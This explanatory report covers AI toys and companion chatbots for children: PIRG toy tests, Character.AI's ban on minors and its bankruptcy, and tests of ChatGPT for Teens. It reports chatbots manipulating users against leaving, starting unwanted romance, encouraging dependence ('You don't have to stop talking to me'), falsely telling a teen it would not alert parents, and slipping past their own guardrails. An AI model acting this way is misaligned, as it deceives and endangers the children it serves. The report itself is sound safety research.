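PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The Alilo bunny, sold for children as young as three, again gave sexual advice. It also suggested looking under the kitchen sink when asked about plastic bags, and offered to help check. In both toys, the filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

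The longer tests matter because a child may talk to a toy all afternoon. The pattern matches the rise in unsafe replies that Liao and colleagues measured in longer chats with AI companions. A toy that started afresh every few minutes might have avoided some of these answers, but it would also have lost the details of a pretend game, such as that the child was a pirate and the sofa was a ship.

The manufacturers' efforts had mixed results. FoloToy, which makes Kumma, temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after the 2025 tests, and a year later Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but its bunny failed again. So a company can make a chatbot toy considerably safer, but a parent in a shop can't tell which toys are safer. The stated age may not help either, since Daily Voice reported that many Amazon listings promoted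 toys for three-year-olds while giving an age range that began at 16 or older. More than 155 child safety groups and experts have asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show that they are safe.

PIRG's testers were adults looking for failures, and most four-year-olds will never ask a toy panda about safe words, so the tests show what the toys can say but not how often children hear it. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses in Common Sense Media's tests were unsuitable for children, but that figure also depends on what the testers asked. However, a young child might well ask where to find plastic bags, which can suffocate a three-year-old.

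### Toys that follow a script

Older talking toys could not have given these answers. Blake and colleagues describe Furby (1998) and Hello Barbie (2015) as "fundamentally scripted". Furby seemed to learn because it gradually moved from a list of gibberish words to English. A reviewer can listen to 500 recorded lines of about five seconds each in under an hour, and a toy limited to those lines will never list places to find knives.

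A script doesn't solve every problem PIRG found. Someone could easily write and approve the line "Please don't go!", so a company also needs a rule against lines that make children feel guilty for leaving. PIRG's December 2025 report goes further, arguing that AI toys should be "neither designed nor marketed as emotional companions" (quoted in The National, 2025). A script also doesn't protect privacy if the toy has to listen. PIRG found that Grok and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. A bear that plays a recording when a child squeezes its paw avoids this problem because it needs no microphone.

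Young children may also lose less from a script than the word "restricted" suggests. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy. A rag doll says nothing, so the child invents both sides of the conversation. A bear that can talk about anything may leave her less to invent, especially if it talks a lot. For pretend play at four or five, a toy with a few silly phrases could leave the child more room to invent than one with a language model.

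### What a guide leaves out

This changes when children use a chatbot to make things. Blake and colleagues read 148 posts in which under-18s on Character.AI's Discord forum described their characters, complained or asked for new features. A 14-year-old who loved theatre created "an unhinged group of travelling actors". Another 14-year-old made "fake friends", a trio who exclude the user. A 17-year-old invented a foster care agent who stands up for children. One teenager developed a story about a half-cursed spirit into three books.

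Much of the value for the 14-year-old was probably in thinking of the theatre troupe herself, deciding how unhinged the actors were and finding out what happened when they met her own character. A guided story could include a troupe if its writers thought of one, but a child who chose it from a menu would not be inventing it. A menu would also be a poor substitute for "fake friends", because a scriptwriter can prepare a dialogue about being left out but cannot know what these three people would say at lunch.

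Some users tormented characters, staged crimes and complained when villains started to behave morally. Blake and colleagues compare this play with children starving their characters in *The Sims*, and argue that it can be a way to test limits without hurting anyone. They don't claim that all of it is harmless. They also can't tell when a character that comforts a teenager before a maths test begins to delay help that the teenager needs. Their only evidence was forum posts by enthusiasts, who might not mention uses that embarrassed them.

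The posts also show that open-ended chat can take control away from a child. Users complained that characters kept starting romances they hadn't asked for. One wrote a scene in which a 16-year-old character sought comfort from a foster father, who kept trying to touch her. Others wanted stories about siblings, but the characters insisted that the siblings weren't really related. Meanwhile, the filters blocked ordinary fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village.

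Some limits would therefore give these users more of what they wanted. One user asked that characters get consent before starting a romance. Blake and colleagues suggest prepared scenes with clear genres, such as adventure or spooky. A platform could let a child choose "adventure" and block romance throughout the story. The dialogue would still be bounded, and the block would depend on a filter that sometimes fails, but the child could still do what she came to do, which is decide the plot.

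### Different guides for different ages

*'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media advises parents to avoid AI toys for children under five and recommends "extreme caution" from 6 to 13. For parents who want a toy that teaches their four-year-old, the evidence is better for a story with prepared questions, like Xu's, than for a bunny that can discuss anything. The child can still ask her parents about things the story doesn't cover, such as her grandmother's bird.

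Homework has a known goal at any age, so a tutor can withhold answers without depriving students for long of anything they need. It should still let students type, because wrong answers in their own words often show what they have misunderstood. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of an AI mentor that could not supply answers, concludes that such tools' educational value may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and rules around it. The different results in Tennessee and Sierra Leone fit that view, although the trials differed in many other ways.

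Older children lose the most to a guide when they are writing fiction, trying out an identity or working through something that happened to them, because nobody else knows where the conversation should go. That doesn't mean a 13-year-old should have these conversations unsupervised. In March 2025, members of Character.AI's forum ran a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use the platform unsupervised. Of about 4,000 voters, 57% chose 17 and 6% chose 13.

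## What happened when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors?

Character.AI restricted open-ended chat to users aged 18 and over, seven months after members of its forum voted on the youngest suitable age for unsupervised use. Younger users could keep their accounts, but the company moved them to a narrower mode called Stories.

### From the lawsuits to the ban

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. He had exchanged messages with a character minutes before he died, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

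His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Two Texas families also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. The Texas suit alleges that a chatbot told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide in early 2026, so those cases ended without a verdict on whether its chatbots had caused the harm.

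Character.AI first tried to restrict what characters could say to teenagers. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of changes to companion apps, describes a version for teens that kept open-ended chat but limited romantic and mature conversations. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

Character.AI gave two reasons for ending open-ended chat for minors. News reports and regulators had raised questions about the content teenagers might see, and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly", as SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company. The second reason concerns relational harm. The company also had legal reasons to act, since it faced several lawsuits and the FTC was questioning it and six other companies about their chatbots' effects on children.

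Until the ban took effect, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It decided whom to limit by judging users' ages from the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. SiliconANGLE put the under-18s at about 10% of 20 million users, or roughly two million people. That figure may leave out children who had given a false age.

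Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". But she objected that the company had not dealt with the possible psychological effects of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on its characters. She also pointed out that features that encourage dependence would remain for adults.

### What Stories restricts

Character.AI launched Stories on the day it ended open-ended chat for minors. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares the format to choose-your-own-adventure apps. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. AI produces an illustrated story and stops frequently to let the user choose what happens next. Users can replay a story with different choices to get another ending.

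The ban therefore changed what teenagers could enter much more than what the model could write. After typing the premise, the user only chooses among branches, as in menu chat. The model still writes the story, so only its training and the company's guardrails protect the child from a cruel or sexual page, though a user who types only once has fewer chances to steer the model towards one.

The lonely 14-year-old who wants to write "nobody likes me" could use that as a premise in Stories. She might get a story about a girl at a new school and choose whether the girl eats alone or asks to join a table. But she couldn't tell a character what happened at her own lunch, and no character would ask her about it the next day. That limit is largely intentional, because Stories replaces a continuing exchange with episodes about somebody else. The company also said that Stories would not reuse sensitive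 content from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025).

The separation isn't complete, because Stories is built around the platform's characters and a teenager attached to one may be able to cast it in story after story. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that under-18s also kept several other features, including an interactive feed and tools for making images and videos. YPulse reports that the new format did not convince safety advocates.

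### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

The ban hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Do and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues that found losing access was highly distressing for some Character.AI users. To find out how common such reactions are, Do's team collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. The cases came from 19 platforms and included shutdowns, new models, stricter filters and Character.AI's limits on minors. In half of them, the platform acted at least partly for safety or to comply with laws or other companies' rules.

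The team used an interrupted time series to analyse the 19 of 30 cases that had a clear starting date and enough Reddit posts. This method compares what happened after a change with a projection of the earlier trend.

1. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the platforms, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it.
2. Classifiers marked those that showed signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, which gave a daily share for each. A word list measured the emotional tone of language about grief.
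3. The team took the same measurements in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for changes that had nothing to do with companions.
4. They fitted a model to all 19 cases together, so that cases with little data could draw on the others.

In simplified form, the model is:

level on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cx* + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the earlier trend, and *x* stands for the levels in the comparison forums. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 from the day it happens, so *θ* is the immediate jump and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend afterwards.

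The table shows the jumps as changes in odds. A dash means that the team found no effect clear enough to report.

| Signs of | Average case | Extra rise if relationship features were lost | Extra rise if users got no help with the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |
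| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |

If 200 of every 10,000 posts showed suicidal thoughts before an average change, about 222 would show them just after it, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Language about grief also became more emotionally intense, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The larger numbers in the third column come from comparing two kinds of case. In the first, the platform removed or severely restricted something users relied on to keep the relationship going. In the second, it changed only the quality or convenience of the service. A ban on open-ended chat would almost certainly belong with the first kind, because it can end what mattered to the user even if the company keeps the app and its characters.

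Something similar had already happened at Replika, which removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023 but still let users talk to their companions. Do and colleagues summarize research by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that users felt their companion had become someone else, they mourned it, and their mental health got worse. Those users were presumably mostly adults, and sexual role-play is very different from a 15-year-old's adventure stories, but both groups lost a relationship with a character that still existed.

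The distress may not last long. On average, signs of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the initial rise in about 15 days. The extra loneliness among users who got no help would disappear in about 10 days. However, some of this apparent recovery may have come from unhappy users leaving the forum. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people end up better off, since early distress can come before a long-term benefit, as it does when people quit smoking.

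Do and colleagues give no separate estimate for Character.AI's ban, and their average could overstate or understate the reaction to it. They mostly included changes that users had visibly objected to, which would make changes look more upsetting than they usually are. But adults also post in Character.AI's forums, and their posts could hide a strong reaction among the minority who lost access. The model also allows only one starting date per case. If the team used 25 November for the ban, they would have counted any distress in the four weeks after the announcement as part of the normal level, making the ban look less upsetting than it was.

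The measurements are also indirect. A classifier can mislabel "I'm going to die without my bot" as a sign of suicidal thoughts, and the share of distressed posts can rise because upset people post more, even if no more people are upset. The team found no clear difference between changes that affected vulnerable groups, such as children, and changes that affected everyone, but with only 19 cases, this is weak evidence that teenagers cope as well as adults.

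### Where some of the users went

After the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers answered them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four people who had built one.

Dennis Colley launched HereHaven in January 2026 and described its main users as "16 to 25, give or take". "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," he said. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit forums where he can promote it. Minh Luong said that users of his platform, OpenCharacter, came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities, and that he got the first 10,000 partly by commenting on Reddit posts.

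These services had fewer protections than the one the teenagers had left. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed required only a ticked box as proof of age. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter let users connect models whose safety training had been removed. Luong said that most chats there were romantic or sexual role-play and that the users seemed young, though he collected no data on their ages. Campo could read every conversation on Seewa AI, though the site told users their chats were encrypted. He had also set up automatic emails to people who stopped replying, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

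Some of the problems with these services also existed on the larger apps. The Bureau also cites research by De Freitas on 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to companions on the six most downloaded apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of cases, the reply used some form of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A teenager who moved to a small site may have encountered more sexual content and had less privacy, but she had probably already encountered characters that discouraged her from leaving.

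The Bureau's reporting proves that displacement happened, but not how much. Even if all of Seewa AI's nearly 400 users had come because of the ban, they would make up 0.02% of the roughly two million minors affected. OpenCharacter had 100,000 users by Luong's count, which would be 5% on the same assumption. The true share must be smaller, since many of its users were probably adults and some may have joined before the ban. But there are dozens of such sites, as well as large uncensored platforms, and teenagers could also have moved to a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to play the same character.

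The ban's effect on total harm depends on what share of the banned users moved to other companion services and how harmful those services are. If a third moved to services three times as harmful, and the rest stopped using companions, the total harm would be the same as before. If only one in 20 moved, the new services would have to be 20 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. Without knowing the share, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

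### Whether the ban made teenagers safer

There is even less evidence of reduced harm. Engadget's launch report gives no figures on the use of Stories. Do and colleagues measured distress when companions changed, but not any harm the changes prevented. The Bureau did not try to count the teenagers who were better off.

Some minors could also have stayed in open-ended chat by passing as adults. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, says that users can easily enter a fake age, but does not say how often this happens. Its undated page describes the ban as still in preparation and does not mention the new age checks, so the claim may apply only to the old system. A teenager who got through would have had the adult version, without the protections Character.AI had built for teens.

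Character.AI may have had better information than anyone else. It gave risk scores to users it had flagged, according to a California attorney general's press release summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). But risky chats by known minors were bound to fall once the company ended open-ended chat for them, so a drop would not show that the teenagers were safer. Finding that out would require following them outside the app and asking about their sleep, friends, thoughts of self-harm and use of other chatbots.

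A company planning a similar ban could make the effects much easier to measure by choosing at random when each user loses access. Character.AI was already removing access in stages, so it could have randomly assigned some teenagers to lose open-ended chat in the first week and others in the fourth. Researchers could then have compared the two groups during the weeks in between to learn how much distress the ban caused and how many users looked for a replacement, and no one would have kept open-ended chat past the planned date.

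### How to withdraw a companion

Warning people in advance probably helps. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they knew an immersive AI interaction was about to end. The warning helped strongly attached people most. In Do's own data, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but signs of depression then rose by an additional 1.4% a day. Character.AI announced its ban 27 days ahead. Soulmate, a companion app that closed completely, gave its users about a week. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of them, and many described the loss as a death.

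The falling time limit was sensible because it gave teenagers time to get used to evenings without the app, but it could also have made the remaining minutes feel more precious. A study by Do and colleagues compared cases with and without help for users, but did not test whether a gradual withdrawal is easier than a single cut-off.

Practical help seems to matter more than explanations. Do's team counted things such as exporting conversations, a farewell interaction, refunds and mental health resources as practical help, but not an apology. Character.AI let minors keep reading their old chats, according to EMARKETER. Embodied, the maker of the children's companion robot Moxie, went further when it ran out of money. It warned families and released a way to keep the robot's basic functions working. Researchers still found that children were distressed, so good preparation at best reduces the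 distress.

Some of this help conflicts with the reason for a ban. Do and colleagues suggest offering temporary access to the old version, which makes sense if a company is only updating its model. But if the company is removing a companion because the relationship may be harmful, temporary access prolongs any harm.

Exporting chats is a harder case because it lets a teenager keep something she may have spent a year writing, but also gives her the material to rebuild the character elsewhere. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classified as probably relevant to teenagers. One user had copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another said that a character rebuilt on a different service would not feel like the same companion. A third had built a replacement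 platform with an AI coding tool rather than wait for access to return. These posts were not specifically about Character.AI's ban.

A company could reasonably let teenagers download their chats, since the stories are theirs and the most determined users will copy them anyway. It could also make the ending clearer. A short goodbye from the character might help if a person writes it. More than a third of goodbyes on popular apps draw a manipulative reply, so it would be unwise to let a model write the last message to an attached 14-year-old. A prepared message can say that the chats are ending, that the user did nothing wrong, and where to find a person to talk to.

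The heaviest users will need the most attention, and the company knows who they are. A teenager who chatted with a character for ten minutes a week will probably be fine with Stories, but one who talked to the same character for hours every night has lost a large part of her day and may never see a helpline link in a blog post.

### Why the bankruptcy is not the price of the ban

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than 11 months after the ban took effect. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators.

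*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. It spent a great deal on running its product and earned little from it. Other companies might take the bankruptcy as a warning against turning away teenagers, but Character.AI's own account points to other causes.

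Losing teenagers may even have saved Character.AI money in the short run. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation. If a free user costs more to serve than she brings in through advertising, the company loses less money when she chats less. Stories also needs computing, so the saving depends on how much teenagers used it.

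The legal costs are also hard to blame on the ban, since the best-known lawsuits came before it and were about what happened in open-ended chat. Restricting chat earlier might have prevented some of them. The ban could still have hurt the business, perhaps by driving away future subscribers or adults who disliked age checks. But Character.AI lost about a tenth of its users and went bankrupt for several reasons, so we can't tell from its case how large that effect was.

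### Who gets the chats

Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was not yet a formal objection. They formally objected in November, when the company chose a $10 million opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before, for its app and user data. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

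The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. They said it covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and that the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. Maryland's attorney general asked the court to change the auction's terms, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The judge let the bid go ahead on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid.

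Smirks and Pangs won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI valued the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer, and says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and maintain its safety standards. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026, with state regulators still objecting. If the court approves them, Character.AI expects to complete the sales around 31 December.

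The company now says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data. This meets one of the states' main concerns, but only for minors the company has identified. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult, her chats will still go to the new owner.

The exclusion also has a downside for the teenagers it protects. Those who stayed after the ban kept their old chats and got Stories, both of which require an account. It is unclear from the announcement whether they will be able to open new accounts under the new owner, or what will happen to the old ones. In October the company reminded users that they could export their data. Teenagers who still reread their old chats would be wise to export them before the end of the month.

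## Can open conversation be kept for teenagers and made safer by other means?

Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI, Google and Meta have kept it for teenagers in their main assistants and tried to make it safer by changing how the model responds to young users, limiting when they can use it and giving parents some control. If these measures work, teenagers lose much less than they would with menu chat or Stories, and have less reason to move to another service.

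### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI was under pressure to protect teenagers by August 2025. Saha and colleagues recount that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company that month, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. PBS reported that researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers had classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies as dangerous. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September.

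OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company turns this version on automatically for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes it as "the same capable ChatGPT" with added protections and study tools. Teenagers can still type whatever they like, and OpenAI expects them to use it for creative projects and everyday questions as well as schoolwork.

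Some of the protections limit topics. A filter that teenagers can't turn off reduces graphic content, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals. Other protections limit the persona the model can adopt. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The rules also forbid sexual or violent role-play in the first person, even if it isn't graphic. The model isn't supposed to play a 14-year-old's boyfriend, but it can still respond when she writes "nobody likes me" and explains what happened at lunch.

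OpenAI also offers Study Mode, which gives students hints and questions instead of answers. A teenager or parent can choose hours when new chats start in this mode. OpenAI includes reminders to take breaks, and a parent can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT.

Parents get these controls only if they link their account to the teenager's, and either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked parent can turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory, but can't read conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent if its trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or possible signs of disordered eating, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert includes the type of concern but no quotes from the teenager.

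Parental controls that don't let parents read everything are a reasonable compromise on privacy. A parent who could read everything might notice trouble sooner, but a teenager who knew that might stop writing about it. But the controls may matter less than they appear to, because many families won't use them. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media don't help most families, who don't understand or adopt them.

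### Meta and Google

Meta first planned to leave its AI characters open to teenagers and let parents decide. In October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with the characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). Parents would also be able to block particular characters and see the topics their children discussed, but not the full chats (Fortune, 2025). They would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

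Three months later, Meta decided to remove teenagers' access to the characters altogether. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, the company disclosed this quietly, days before it was due to go on trial in New Mexico. Meta called the change a temporary pause while it built characters for teenagers. These would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). Teenagers could still use Meta AI (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*).

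Meta had therefore restricted the personas available to teenagers but kept open-ended conversation. A teenager could still type anything to the assistant, including a request to play a character, and the answer would depend on the assistant's training and guardrails. The planned characters would be a loose form of bounded dialogue and would need the usual exception for messages that show distress.

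Meta has since accepted time limits in a settlement about social media rather than chatbots. In August 2026, it agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and to change its apps for teenagers, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Minors will get at most two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with blocks at night. Teenagers can't turn off the daily limit, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

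The two-hour limit binds Meta for up to five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, Meta must cut the limit to one hour and keep it for ten years, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026). Meta argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". The company has an interest in making this argument, because it would benefit if its rivals had to accept the same limits. But the condition is a clever way to address the problem, because the strictest limit applies only once teenagers have fewer unrestricted apps to move to. Regulators could try something similar with companion chatbots, although getting dozens of small developers to agree would be harder.

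Google offers versions of Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers. According to *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens*, a news report, Common Sense Media found that Gemini clearly told children it was a computer and not a friend, which is a limit on persona, but that both versions appeared to be based on the adult one. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rates both versions "high risk" and Meta AI an "unacceptable risk".

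### How ChatGPT's protections did in a test

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts after ChatGPT for Teens came out, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. According to its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT refused open requests for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the release.

Testers had more success when they behaved as if they were in a relationship with ChatGPT. If they wrote "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as their partner. ChatGPT also broke the rule on violent role-play. After refusing to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it began the scene in the next sentence.

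Study Mode was easy to avoid. During hours set by a parent, a student could delete "@study" from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Outside those hours, a reminder to use Study Mode appeared in 91% of the 80 runs, but ChatGPT did the homework in all of them. If students rely on ChatGPT as the Turkish students relied on GPT Base, an optional tutor won't protect those who most want the answer.

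The most serious results were about crises. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor.

| Share of replies to these prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
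| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Some topics changed more than the averages did. For depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them.

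Clinicians judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie count, for example, and recognized that her fainting and irregular heartbeat were dangerous. But only 13% of its replies to these prompts contained a question after the launch, compared with nearly all of them before. If a girl asks how to bandage a deep cut without telling her mother, asking whether she is safe now may be as important as giving her a phone number.

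The new teen settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between July and September. The institute also did not measure how consistently its raters scored the replies. Neither problem matters much to a parent deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT now, since a quarter of the replies still lacked a resource that the psychiatrists wanted.

ChatGPT changed least in how it talked about itself. It still told testers its favourite colour. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it acknowledged the friends' concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The replies were nearly the same before and after the launch, even though OpenAI had promised that the model would not imply feelings or encourage dependence.

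The institute applies this standard so strictly that it also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me". A chatbot that avoided all such phrases might sound cold to a distressed teenager, and the test didn't measure whether the phrases make anyone dependent. Inviting a teenager to keep talking when her friends are worried is a much clearer failure.

### Whether parents get the alerts

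To test the alerts, the institute linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts. Testers then spent between five minutes and an hour on each teenage account describing a crisis. They posed, for example, as a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply and a 16-year-old who made herself vomit up to twice a day. No parent account received an alert.

OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later updated a help page to mention the delay. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion. OpenAI's objection weakens the result, but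 the delay is itself a problem for families, because a parent who links accounts out of an urgent worry may get no alert for the first few hours.

Two accounts that testers had used for weeks did trigger alerts, but only four in total. Before the launch, testers used one account to send 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they sent 251 such prompts from the other account, which triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish it, especially since the older accounts had also been linked for longer.

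The delay matters more than the low number of alerts, since a parent doesn't need 251 of them. The institute reports that some AI mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. ChatGPT serves far more people, and OpenAI has reviewers check self-harm and eating concerns before it sends an alert. This review probably slows the alerts but prevents some false alarms.

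Some of the missing alerts may not have been failures. One of the invented users, Amara, is a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother is dead and whose father is abusive. The tester playing her wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." An alert to him could have put a real girl in her situation in more danger. A human reviewer might notice this, but a teenager can link to only one parent, so the reviewer would have no other relative on the account to alert.

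ChatGPT also told a tester on a linked account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believes this may write things she would otherwise keep to herself, and may feel betrayed when her mother gets an email. The model should at least have access to the alert settings and describe them truthfully.

Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, wants the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it fixes these problems. That would protect teenagers from ChatGPT's mistakes, but some would presumably take the same questions to a chatbot with fewer protections.

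### Crisis tests and benchmarks

Older tests of other chatbots mostly found worse results. In simulated crises cited by Saha and colleagues, companion chatbots pointed teenagers to relevant help only 10% of the time, whereas ChatGPT offered a resource in 74% of replies to prompts that called for one. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a general assistant with protections for teenagers handles a crisis better than a typical companion did in 2025.

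General assistants were also unreliable that year. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts and found that they missed warning signs of conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how much it helps to tell a model that it is talking to a child. The researchers wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, based on situations parents and teachers had described online. Thirteen models answered the questions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, clarity for a child and emotional support.

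With no sign that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the instructions mentioned a child aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8. The best, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98, and small models from OpenAI and Google reached about 4.9. Only a sentence in the instructions had changed, so a company that knows a user's age can improve open-ended chat cheaply. The test did not cover teenagers, though, and a model that scores well on single questions can still do badly in a conversation. In simulated conversations with several turns, quality fell by as much as 0.96 points.

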